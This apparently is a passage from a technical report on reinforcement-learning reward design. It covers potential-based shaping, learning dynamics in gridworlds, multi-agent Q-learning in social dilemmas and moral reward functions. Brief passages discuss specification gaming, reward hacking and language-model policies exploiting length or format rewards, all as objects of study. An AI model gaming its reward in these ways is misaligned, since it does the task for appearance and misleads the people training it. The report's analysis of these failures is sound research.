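| Added reward | Good standing: cooperate / defect | Bad standing: cooperate / defect | Return from constant cooperation | Return from constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
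| Shaping with k = 10 | −5 / −6 | 3 / 2 | −6.25 | −5.5 |
| Flat bonus of 2 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 6.25 | 4.5 |

Both additions make cooperating worth 1 more than defecting in the current round, in either state, so a designer who checked only single-round rewards could not tell them apart. Under shaping, constant defection still returns 0.75 more than constant cooperation, as it does with no addition. Under the flat bonus, constant cooperation returns 1.75 more than constant defection.

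Increasing k does not help, because the amount taken back grows with it. If defection is optimal under the payoffs, the designer has to change the payoffs, for example by adding a fine for defecting. Shaping in the strict sense can help an agent learn to cooperate only when cooperation is already optimal.

The theorem also applies to faulty rewards. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) adds potential-based shaping to a deliberately flawed proxy reward because random exploration rarely finds any reward in that environment, and the shaping leaves the flaw unchanged.

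### The last state of an episode

When an episode ends, no later step subtracts the final state's score. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Grześ for the remedy of giving every terminal state a score of zero.

Suppose the environment of good and bad standing ends after a known number of rounds, with γ = 0.9. In the final round, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, and no later round offsets that gain. If the designer leaves a score of 2 on good standing after that round, cooperating earns an extra 1.8 that no later round subtracts, so cooperation becomes the optimal last move (own arithmetic). With a terminal score of zero, both moves receive the same addition, so defecting stays optimal and shaping gives no incentive to an agent that plays only one round.

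During learning, the zero rule can give the agent more shaping reward for dying than for moving toward the goal. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's gridworlds, a strip of lava with a single gap separates the agent from the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. Their scores are negative distances to the goal, running from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The score also becomes zero when the episode ends for any other reason, including death. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step forward earns about 0.12.

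Dying never becomes optimal, because the discounted shaping total is the same whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal pays the task reward. But an untrained agent receives the rewards one step at a time, and shaping can make it die more often early in training. With the wider of the two fields of view tested, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava when scores were based on straight-line distance, compared with 23% without shaping. With the narrower view, shaping raised the share from 19% to 58%. This matters if early mistakes are harmful in themselves, even though the optimal policy is unchanged.

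### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora compared a tabular Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the score Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. He showed that, given the same experiences, the two tables change by the same amounts at every step.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.01 and good standing has a score of 5. One learner starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards. If it defects in good standing, it gets 4 from the game and −5 from the shaping, so its entry moves from 0 to −0.01. The other learner starts with both entries for good standing at 5 and gets only the 4 from the game for the same action. Its new estimate is 1 below the old entry, so the entry moves from 5 to 4.99. The tables still differ by 5 for both actions, so the same action has the higher entry in each. Greedy and epsilon-greedy agents therefore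 choose actions with the same probabilities under either table. Wiewiora concludes that in environments with separate, countable states, a designer could set the initial values instead of using shaping.

Shaping can help in a dilemma where cooperation is already optimal. Without shaping, the first updates in good standing favour defecting. With a score of 5, the first cooperation moves its entry to 0.025 and the first defection moves its entry to −0.01, so the early updates favour cooperating. At γ = 0.2, where defection is optimal, a score of 10 would also draw the agent towards cooperation at first, and the agent would then have to unlearn cooperating (own arithmetic).

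The best score for a state is its optimal value, the return from acting optimally from that state. In the environment of good and bad standing with γ = 0.9, these values are 30 and 28. Using them as scores changes the rewards to 0 for cooperating and −0.8 for defecting, in both states (own arithmetic). The agent then receives the whole long-term loss from defecting in the round in which it defects, so even an agent that ignores future rewards would cooperate.

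A designer who knows the optimal values has already solved the problem, so Ng, Harada and Russell used estimates. In a gridworld where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, they estimated each state's value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers the optimal policies but not the speed of learning, which a bad score can reduce without limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two plausible scores in the lava gridworld, training agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. With the wider view, the success rate averaged over training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 when the potential followed the shortest safe path, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 when the potential followed the straight line. The difference between the last two was not statistically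 significant, given ten runs each. Distance along the safe path led the agent to the gap, while straight-line distance did not account for the lava.

The better score, based on shortest paths, did not reliably help, however. In a second gridworld, with a wall in place of the lava and a narrower view, agents never learned in three of the ten runs with this score, but they learned in every unshaped run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small side effect of discounting. A potential-based reward gives an agent with a negative score a little reward for standing still, and without discounting these rewards add up. In the failed runs, agents did collect more total reward in episodes that timed out than in episodes where they reached the goal. But when the researchers shifted the scores so that standing still was penalized, two of ten runs still failed. They leave the cause open. Wiewiora's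 equivalence does not settle the question, because it applies to tables of values, and these agents used neural networks and saw only part of the grid.

Only the claim that the best policy stays the same has been proved. Whether learning speeds up depends on the score and has to be measured.

### Several learners

When more than one agent is learning, there may be no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria instead. If the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which shaping does not change the best reply. Every Nash equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium, no matter how many players receive shaping.

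They also show that shaping can change which equilibrium the learners reach, because it changes what each agent tries and therefore what the others experience. For example, in the Stag Hunt with payoffs T = 4, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1, the learners can settle on both hunting the stag or both hunting the hare.

If each learner currently hunts the stag 40% of the time, hunting the stag yields 2.6 on average and hunting the hare 2.8, so both learners start to hunt the hare more often. Giving the state after a stag hunt a score of 1, with γ = 0.9, at first adds 0.9 to hunting the stag, which makes it look better than hunting the hare by 0.7. As both learners hunt the stag more often, each may find its partner doing so more than half the time, which makes the stag the better choice under the original payoffs alone. The learners will later learn that the next step cancels the 0.9, but by then they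 will prefer the stag without it. If the partner had stayed at 40%, the agent would eventually have returned to the hare. Scoring the state after a hare hunt instead would push both learners towards hunting the hare (own derivation).

The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so shaping cannot influence which equilibrium learners reach. Repeated play can have several, and there shaping can make a difference. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) built learners for the repeated game that could lead adaptive opponents into stable cooperation and also learn a best reply to a fixed opponent. Devlin and Kudenko report that earlier applications of potential-based shaping made learners more likely to reach an equilibrium with higher returns, though they say this depends on a good heuristic. Shaping is therefore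 more useful for designing cooperating agents than the single-agent theorem suggests, provided that the payoffs already support a cooperative equilibrium.

### Shaping in the training of language models

A language model in training often receives one reward at the end of a long answer, for example 1 if the answer is correct. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey the rewards that researchers add to this one for length, format, style, readability and progress between steps. They describe reward shaping as speeding up learning or steering behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy".

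The theorem does not guarantee that a plain length penalty or format bonus will leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each token (a word or part of a word) subtracts 0.001. Solving a problem that takes 1,200 tokens then yields a total reward of −0.2, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up at once (own arithmetic). Yang, Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that every extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

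Under strict shaping, by contrast, the added rewards have the same sum whatever the model writes. Nearly all language-model training uses a discount factor of 1, so if the finished answer has a potential of zero, that sum is minus the potential of the prompt. *Length Value Model* (2026) builds such a potential from a prediction of the remaining length. The resulting rewards give the model feedback on length during the answer, but they do not make short answers worth more in the end.

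Several recent proposals try to keep the guarantee while giving earlier feedback:

- *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies potentials to the whole history of a multi-turn task, on the usual conditions that the discount factors match and the final potential is zero.
- *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) divides the score of a complete answer among its tokens. It reports faster learning and a proof that certain additive ways of dividing the score preserve the optimal policy.
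- *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* takes the potential from a language model's judgments. Its pilot experiment ran without the shaping, so whether those judgments speed up learning remains untested.

Whether the optimal policy stays the same is harder to judge when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a method that keeps improving its potential as the agent learns, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, for the claim that the optimal policy does not change. *Length Value Model*, however, says that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

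The cancellation in the proof suggests how both can be right. It works as long as each step subtracts the same score that the previous step added, even if the designer has since revised the scores. Suppose cooperating earns γ × 10 and the designer then lowers the score of good standing from 10 to 8. If the next step subtracts the old 10, the net effect is zero. If it subtracts the new 8, the agent keeps 2γ as a flat bonus for cooperating (own derivation).

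## The view that the learning process matters as much as the rewards

Researchers who study learning dynamics doubt that the optimal policy of a small environment predicts what a learner will end up doing, even though a designer can compute that policy. The same rewards can produce different policies, depending on exploration, the learning rate, the discount factor and which other agents are learning.

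### A pit with a positive reward

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser tool for teaching Q-learning to undergraduates. An agent starts in one corner of a 5×5 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two of the other cells are walls and two are pits. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling into a pit, and both end the episode. Any other move has a reward of −0.1, including a bump, which is a move into a wall or off the grid that leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.95.

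The shortest route to the goal consists of seven ordinary steps and the step onto the goal, so its return is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = −0.60 + 6.98 = 6.38

Either pit is four steps from the start. If a pit earns p, the return from walking into one is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × p = −0.285 + 0.857p

The two returns are equal when p is 7.774, and Jueng found the same threshold numerically. Below this threshold, the goal is the best destination from every cell, because even an agent next to a pit is at most five steps from the goal, and a goal five steps away is worth 7.774 (own derivation). An agent at the start gets a higher return by walking into a pit when p is above the threshold.

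Students can edit the rewards, and the lesson plan asks them to try pit rewards of 5 and 20. Jueng ran both cases with ten random seeds each, training for 600 episodes with epsilon at 0.3.

| Pit reward | Return from the pit route | Return from the goal route | Optimal destination | Learned destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 seeds |
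| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 seeds |

With a pit reward of 5, the agents learned a policy that was suboptimal even under the reward they trained on. All Q-values start at zero. When the agent first falls into a pit, the Q-value for that last step rises to 1.5 at the tool's default learning rate of 0.3. Later visits spread this value back towards the start, and the agent begins to head for the pit. Falling in ends the episode, so the agent would need several well-placed random moves in one episode to get past the pits and discover the goal. In Jueng's runs, every training episode ended in a pit.

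Jueng calls this an exploration failure and uses "reward misspecification" only for the pit reward of 20, where the agent correctly maximises a badly written reward. DeepMind (2020) similarly attributes specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

The two faults look identical to someone watching the agent, but they need different remedies. More exploration would only help the agent find the pit sooner when the pit reward is 20, but it should help when the reward is 5. If epsilon is 1, the agent's moves do not depend on the rewards, so it would reach the goal as often as in the standard grid, where Jueng found that purely random exploration was enough to learn the optimal route. This is an inference, since Jueng ran the edited rewards only with epsilon at 0.3. Jueng reports first mistaking the result at 5 for reward hacking, and recommends comparing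 the learned policy with the computed optimal one before deciding what went wrong.

Someone who thinks the rewards determine the policy could reply that a competent learner would have found the goal. Jueng's other tests give this reply some support. With the standard rewards, agents learned the optimal route with epsilon at 0.05, 0.3 and 1, and with learning rates of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9. The details of learning began to matter when the designer placed a smaller reward closer to the start than the larger one. Social dilemmas commonly have this structure, with an immediate reward for defecting and a later one for cooperating.

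Agents solved the standard grid with the discount factor, gamma, at 0.5 or 0.95 but never at 0. When gamma is 0, every move from the start is worth −0.1, so moving toward the goal is worth no more than any other move. Better exploration cannot fix this, because changing gamma has changed which policy is optimal.

A student can also misspecify the reward without changing the penalty for pits. Suppose the student raises the penalty for an ordinary step to c, hoping to make the agent hurry, and leaves the penalty for a bump at 0.1. The goal route then returns 6.98 − 6.03c, while bumping into the edge of the grid forever returns −0.1 / 0.05 = −2. Bumping is better once c exceeds about 1.49, so the agent should then stay in its corner. This assumes that the bump penalty replaces the step penalty. If the agent received both, bumping forever would always return less than walking to the goal. The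 goal would then remain optimal until c reached about 4.9, above which the agent would do better to end the episode early by walking into a pit, even at −10 (own arithmetic).

Even with the step penalty set to zero, discounting gives shorter routes a higher return. With gamma at 0.95, the shortest route returns 6.98 and a route two steps longer returns 6.30 (own arithmetic). Jueng therefore overstates the effect of removing the penalty when he tells students in the lesson plan that the agent then "stops hurrying".

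### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Jueng's diagnosis depends on solving the environment, which few designers do. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching the trained agent. When an agent's performance levelled off too low, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings (respondents could choose both). Watching the agent would not have shown which of the two was at fault.

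Booth and colleagues used a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty to find out how much a reward function's success depends on the learner. One corner holds food and another holds water. The agent can move, eat or drink on each of 200 steps. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Its true reward is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

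The designer sets four constants, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues chose each constant from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded combinations that obviously encoded the wrong task, and kept 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each one, repeated this with different settings, and ranked the functions by the true reward that the agents collected during training. For other algorithms, which take longer to train, they used 107 functions written by people. Kendall's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

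| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Gamma 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Gamma 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C, two policy-gradient algorithms | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs among PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.11, a reward function that beats another at one learning rate also beats it at the other learning rate only about 55% of the time, ignoring ties (own calculation). Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative in the settings the designer tried but loses to it across a wider range of settings.

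The comparisons of gamma, the discount factor, are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because changing gamma can change the optimal policy. One reward function gives −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.1 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Over 1,000 repeats, it did well with gamma at 0.99, averaging between about 91,000 and 107,000 steps without hunger out of a possible 400,000. With gamma at 0.5, it averaged between 2,000 and 18,000.

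Drinking doubles the agent's penalty per step until it eats, and the first meal comes several steps later even if the food is as close to the water as the smaller grid allows. With gamma at 0.5, a thirsty agent at the water gets a return of −0.1 if it stays thirsty forever and about −0.12 if it drinks and then walks to the food (own arithmetic). The optimal policy is therefore to go hungry, so a designer could have predicted the agent's poor performance from the rewards and the discount factor.

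Changing the learning rate does not change the optimal policy, so that comparison is cleaner. A reward function with constants of −0.5, −0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, in the same order, averaged between 70,000 and 85,000 at a learning rate of 0.05 and between 20,000 and 35,000 at 0.25. However, the score covers all of training, so a low value may reflect slow learning rather than a bad final policy. Chance also changes the order of rankings based on ten agents each. Still, the largest differences between settings held up when Booth and colleagues repeated those comparisons 1,000 times, so the effect is real even if the correlations overstate it somewhat.

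They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. Using the plain measure as the reward, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet all but one participant added other rewards.

Of the 30 submitted reward functions, 25 had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) were misspecified for at least some layouts of a grid with at most 36 cells.

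Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to participants ranking the four conditions from worst to best and assigning numbers to match, which 83% of them did. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible alone, but the agent adds them up over time. The optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever, earning 0.3 per step, because a trip to the food risks −1 for every thirsty step on the way back. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that condition.

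Participants also commonly overfit, choosing a reward function that suited the learner they were using. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked for adjacent corners, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a function that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and chose one with much larger constants that scored about 1,000. Booth and colleagues ran these tests with standard settings instead of the participants' own, so a discarded function may well have done worse in the setup its designer was using.

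Proponents of this view recommend writing the reward function twice, once to define the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then retune the second version for a new algorithm without losing track of the goal. This fits the distinction between reward design and strict reward shaping, but it means accepting that no single set of constants is best for every learner.

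### Two Q-learners

When both agents are learning, the outcome depends on how each is trained. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early set of experiments, Sandholm and Crites (1996) paired various Q-learners with either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, as expected for a fixed partner if rewards determine the policy. They all had difficulty against another learner. Aspects of the learning setup that are separate from the payoffs also affected the results. Agents did best if they remembered more past moves, stored their values in a table instead of a recurrent neural network, and explored for longer.

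Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, proved that learners can even cooperate when cooperation is not an equilibrium. Their agents do not remember past moves, so neither can punish a defection and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Earlier experiments with such agents had always ended in defection. The proof assumes a learning rate of 1, which means that each table entry is simply the last payoff from that action, and a probability of exploring close to zero. It also assumes Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent tries an action less often the worse its table entry looks. Under these conditions the agents converge to mutual cooperation if

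R − P > 2(P − S)

and to mutual defection if the inequality is reversed.

The condition comes from comparing how easily each outcome breaks down (own derivation). When both agents defect, their entries are P for defecting and S for cooperating. If one cooperates alone, it gets S and goes back to defecting. They escape only if both cooperate in the same round, which is about as rare as one agent choosing an action whose entry is 2(P − S) lower. When both cooperate, their entries are R for cooperating and P for defecting, left over from the last time they both defected. One defection is enough to end cooperation, but the entry for defecting is R − P lower, so defection is rare if that difference is large.

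A Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has the same greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) as one with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Both quantities are 1 in each game, so a designer calculating a fine for the single-round game would set the same fine in both. But R − P is 1 in the first game, which is less than 2(P − S), and 3 in the second, which is more, since 2(P − S) is 2 in both. Boltzmann learners therefore end up defecting in the first game and cooperating in the second.

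Epsilon-greedy exploration removes the difference. Agents make a mistake equally often whether they expect it to lose them a lot of reward or a little, so the single slip that ends cooperation is always more common than the double slip that starts it. Both pairs should end up defecting (own derivation). With payoffs 5, 4, 1, 0, the rule for choosing random moves can by itself determine whether the agents cooperate or defect.

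A learning rate of 1 with almost no exploration is an unusual setup. Waltman and Kaymak relaxed both assumptions in experiments and reported that their results held up quite well.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* includes a map of how learning rate and discount factor affect two Q-learners, adapted from work by Ding and colleagues (2023). The payoffs are fixed at T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and epsilon at 0.01. The map has three regions:

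- With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, the learners cooperate most of the time.
- With a low learning rate and a low discount factor, some cooperation survives.
- In the remaining region, which includes learners that give little weight to past experience, they always defect.

Near the borders of the high-cooperation region, one learner can earn noticeably more than the other, even though the game treats them the same.

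According to the review, the successful learners sustain cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift. With these payoffs, neither player gains by abandoning that policy if gamma is above 0.2 (own calculation, ignoring exploration). That threshold does not depend on the learning rate, yet raising the learning rate can make the learners defect instead of cooperate. A learner that overwrites most of its old estimate after each round reacts strongly to every random move by its partner, and the partner then has to adapt to behavior that keeps changing.

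The payoffs on the map also satisfy Waltman and Kaymak's condition, since 1 is greater than 0.4. Boltzmann learners without memory would therefore cooperate at a learning rate of 1, where the learners on the map defect. The two setups differ in both exploration rule and what the agents remember, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible, but it does show that fast learning does not always favour defection.

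Other studies in the review also vary the payoffs. In one model, many players learned with neural networks instead of tables. Raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated, while the size of the temptation to defect made little difference. In another model, adding random noise to the payoffs promoted cooperation if the noise included occasional very large values, but Gaussian noise did not.

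### Learners that take the partner's learning into account

An ordinary learner treats its partner as part of a fixed environment. It can learn that defecting increases its immediate reward, but not that defecting will lead the partner to learn to defect in later episodes. Meulemans and colleagues train "learning-aware" agents that can learn this. Each agent plays a long series of episodes while its partner keeps updating its policy. The agent has a memory of earlier episodes, and the training rule credits each action with returns from later episodes as well as the current one.

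They left the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and changed only who trained with whom:

- A learning-aware agent paired with an ordinary learner learned to extort it. It made cooperating the learner's best option while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself.
- Two agents that had each learned to extort ordinary learners moved to mutual cooperation when they then trained against each other.
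- A mixed group of ordinary and learning-aware agents reached cooperation among the learning-aware ones. A group made up only of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection.

Ordinary learners are necessary because they let a learning-aware agent observe how its current behaviour changes a partner's later behaviour. This gives the learning-aware agent a reason to stop defecting and start extorting. Other learning-aware agents do not give in to extortion, so cooperation is the better choice against them. If the group contains only learning-aware agents, no agent observes a partner learning within the series of episodes, and defection persists.

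The same reasoning explains the mixed record of LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an earlier method in which each agent calculates how its own policy will affect its partner's next few updates. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked many updates ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly. Looking further ahead made cooperation less likely here, whereas raising gamma makes it more likely in the map for Q-learners.

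The exact training rule matters too. In a version of the game played by neural networks, agents in a mixed group learned to cooperate under the rule that Meulemans and colleagues derived, but the same networks all ended up defecting under an earlier rule that balances returns from current and later episodes differently.

A learning-aware agent maximises its own return, and whether its partner also benefits depends on the game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained a learning-aware agent called Shaper against ordinary learners in larger gridworlds. In one based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper earned about 22.4 per episode and its partner 21.5, while ordinary learners earned between 5.6 and 7.0. In another, the CoinGame, Shaper earned 4.6 while its partner lost 3.4.

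### Changing the rewards or changing the learner

Khan and colleagues object to reward shaping, broadly defined, which is the more common way of getting agents to cooperate. They observe that methods that avoid constant defection in large environments rely heavily on it, and argue that this "blurs the line" between the social dilemma and the method for solving it. Once a fine is large enough to make cooperation dominant, learning to cooperate is easy, and an algorithm's success is no evidence of how it would handle a real dilemma.

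This is a sound rule for comparing algorithms. But a designer who controls the rewards and wants cooperation has no reason to keep the dilemma. Removing it is simpler than building a learner that can handle it, and the result depends less on the other agents in the group. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach.

The DRIVE method makes agents exchange the differences between their rewards. Once the agents' average rewards settle, this exchange swaps the two players' payoffs whenever only one of them defects. With T, R, P and S at 0, −1, −2 and −3, the lone defector receives −3 and the cooperator 0, so cooperating earns 2 more than defecting whatever the partner does (this report's calculation).

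Altmann and colleagues also found that fixed-size incentives can fail when payoffs grow. When they gradually increased the payoffs during training, greed and fear grew but the incentives did not, and cooperation declined under two earlier methods, including the one by Yang and colleagues. DRIVE maintained cooperation because its agents exchange reward differences, which grow with the payoffs. A designer who uses a fixed incentive to remove a dilemma therefore has to check that the dilemma doesn't return when the payoffs change.

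A designer can also change the payoffs without removing the dilemma. Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for payoffs that lead learners to cooperate quickly, and accepted only values that still define a Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing the payoffs from 4, 3, 2, 1 to 5, 4, 1, 0 has this effect on Waltman and Kaymak's Boltzmann learners. Khan and colleagues' objection does not apply to such a change, because defecting still earns a higher reward in any single round.

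The reply to the objection is weaker when different organisations build the agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that designers cannot train agents jointly if they have to develop them separately. Such a designer cannot set the partner's rewards either. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every cooperative move to one agent's payoffs of 4, 3, 2, 1, and the partner keeps the original payoffs. The agent now cooperates whatever the partner does, so the partner does best by always defecting. In the original payoffs, the agent then earns 1 per round instead of the 2 it would get by defecting as well (own arithmetic). This designer still faces the dilemma, and the agent needs a way to respond to its partner, either by following a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat or by learning how the partner learns.

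## The view that hand-set rewards can teach a norm of cooperation

A designer who cannot set the partner's rewards can still set their own agent's, and these do not have to come from the game's payoffs. The designer can choose a norm, such as "do not defect on someone who has just cooperated", and penalize the agent for breaking it.

When a norm is written as a line of code that subtracts 5 for defecting on a cooperator, anyone can read that line and object to the norm, the number or the cases it leaves out. When a developer instead infers values from human preference data, in which people pick the better of two answers, the values are spread across the weights of a trained model, not written where anyone could read them in a single line.

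A norm's effects depend on how other agents respond to it, so reading the norm is not enough to predict them. Tennant and colleagues warn that building one moral theory into agents without checking how it interacts with others could produce a society of exploiters and defenceless agents. They therefore wrote several theories as reward functions and trained the resulting agents against one another.

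### Five moral rewards

Each moral agent trains only on its moral reward, so the game's payoffs affect its training only if that reward depends on them. The original names are in brackets.

- **Joint payoff** (Utilitarian): the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Conditional fine** (Deontological): −5 for defecting on an opponent who cooperated in the last round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Equality** (Virtue-equality): 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum.
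- **Flat bonus** (Virtue-kindness): 5 for cooperating with anyone, and 0 for defecting.
- **Mixture** (Virtue-mixed): half the equality score, plus 0.5 for cooperating.

The table gives each reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S of 4, 3, 2 and 1 (own arithmetic).

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
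|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Conditional fine, after partner cooperated | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Conditional fine, after partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Flat bonus | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The flat bonus makes cooperation dominant, so cooperating is the better choice even with a partner who always defects. The joint payoff does too, because it is twice the average payoff from *Kant-Q* and so favours the same policies. If its partner always defects, an agent trained on this reward should keep cooperating and receive the lowest payoff in the game indefinitely. The mixture also favours cooperating in every case, though by only 0.2 when the partner defects.

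The equality reward favours doing whatever the partner does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, and an agent loses as much by being exploited as by exploiting. Cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

The conditional fine favours cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated, but leaves the agent indifferent after the partner defects. If the Q-table starts at zero, both entries for a state that follows a defection stay at exactly zero, because neither action earns anything and the agent can avoid every later fine by cooperating (own derivation). Whether the agent retaliates then depends on how the program breaks ties.

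The size of the fine or bonus does not affect the optimal policy here, because the agents do not receive the game's payoffs. A fine added to those payoffs would have to outweigh greed and fear. Without them, a flat bonus of 0.05 would favour the same behaviour as a bonus of 5.

### Results by pairing

Tennant and colleagues added a selfish agent, which trains on its own payoffs, and paired all six types with one another and with copies of themselves in the three games introduced earlier. The agents were tabular Q-learners whose state was the last pair of moves. Each pairing had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. The percentages below describe the final round, when exploration had fallen to zero. "Cooperative agent" means any of the joint-payoff, conditional-fine, flat-bonus and mixture agents, which behaved alike.

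| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | Mutual cooperation 100% | Mutual cooperation 100% | Mutual cooperation 100% |
| Selfish and cooperative | Selfish agent exploits 100% | Selfish agent exploits 56–57%, mutual cooperation over 40% | Selfish agent exploits up to 43%, mutual cooperation over 55% |
| Selfish and equality | Mutual defection 100% | Mutual cooperation 34% | Mutual cooperation 45%, mutual defection 42% |
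| Two equality agents | Mutual defection 50% | Mutual defection 40% | Mutual defection 48% |
| Equality and cooperative | Equality agent exploits 15–20% | No separate figure | Equality agent exploits 13%, mutual cooperation 83% |
| Two selfish agents | Mutual defection 100% | Mutual cooperation 21% | Mutual defection 36% |

The four cooperative types never exploited anyone in any game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited them in every run, earning 4 per round while they earned 1.

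The equality agent avoided this by defecting as well, but two equality agents ended in mutual defection about half the time, as one would expect from a reward that scores mutual defection and mutual cooperation equally. The equality agent also occasionally exploited cooperative partners, although unequal outcomes score only 0.4. Tennant and colleagues traced this to unfinished learning and report that, after 50,000 rounds, the equality agent cooperated in all runs. That makes sense with a cooperative partner, but the reward gives no reason to cooperate with another equality agent, and it gives a reason not to cooperate with a partner who always defects. In the shorter runs, the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards did.

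The selfish agent had not learned optimally either. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 4 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, while the payoffs are reversed in the Stag Hunt. An optimal selfish agent would therefore exploit the joint-payoff and flat-bonus agents in every run of the Volunteer's Dilemma and in no run of the Stag Hunt. In the reported results, the selfish agent exploited them in close to half the runs of each game. It also defected in every run against a fixed tit-for-tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although cooperating is the optimal reply.

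A likely cause is that every entry starts at 0 and rises slowly towards a value of 20 or more. The action a learner currently prefers gets more updates, so its value rises faster and can stay ahead even if the action is worse (own inference). The exploitation figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma is still what one would expect from the rewards, because defecting on an unconditional cooperator is optimal there. The figures for the other two games partly reflect how these agents learn.

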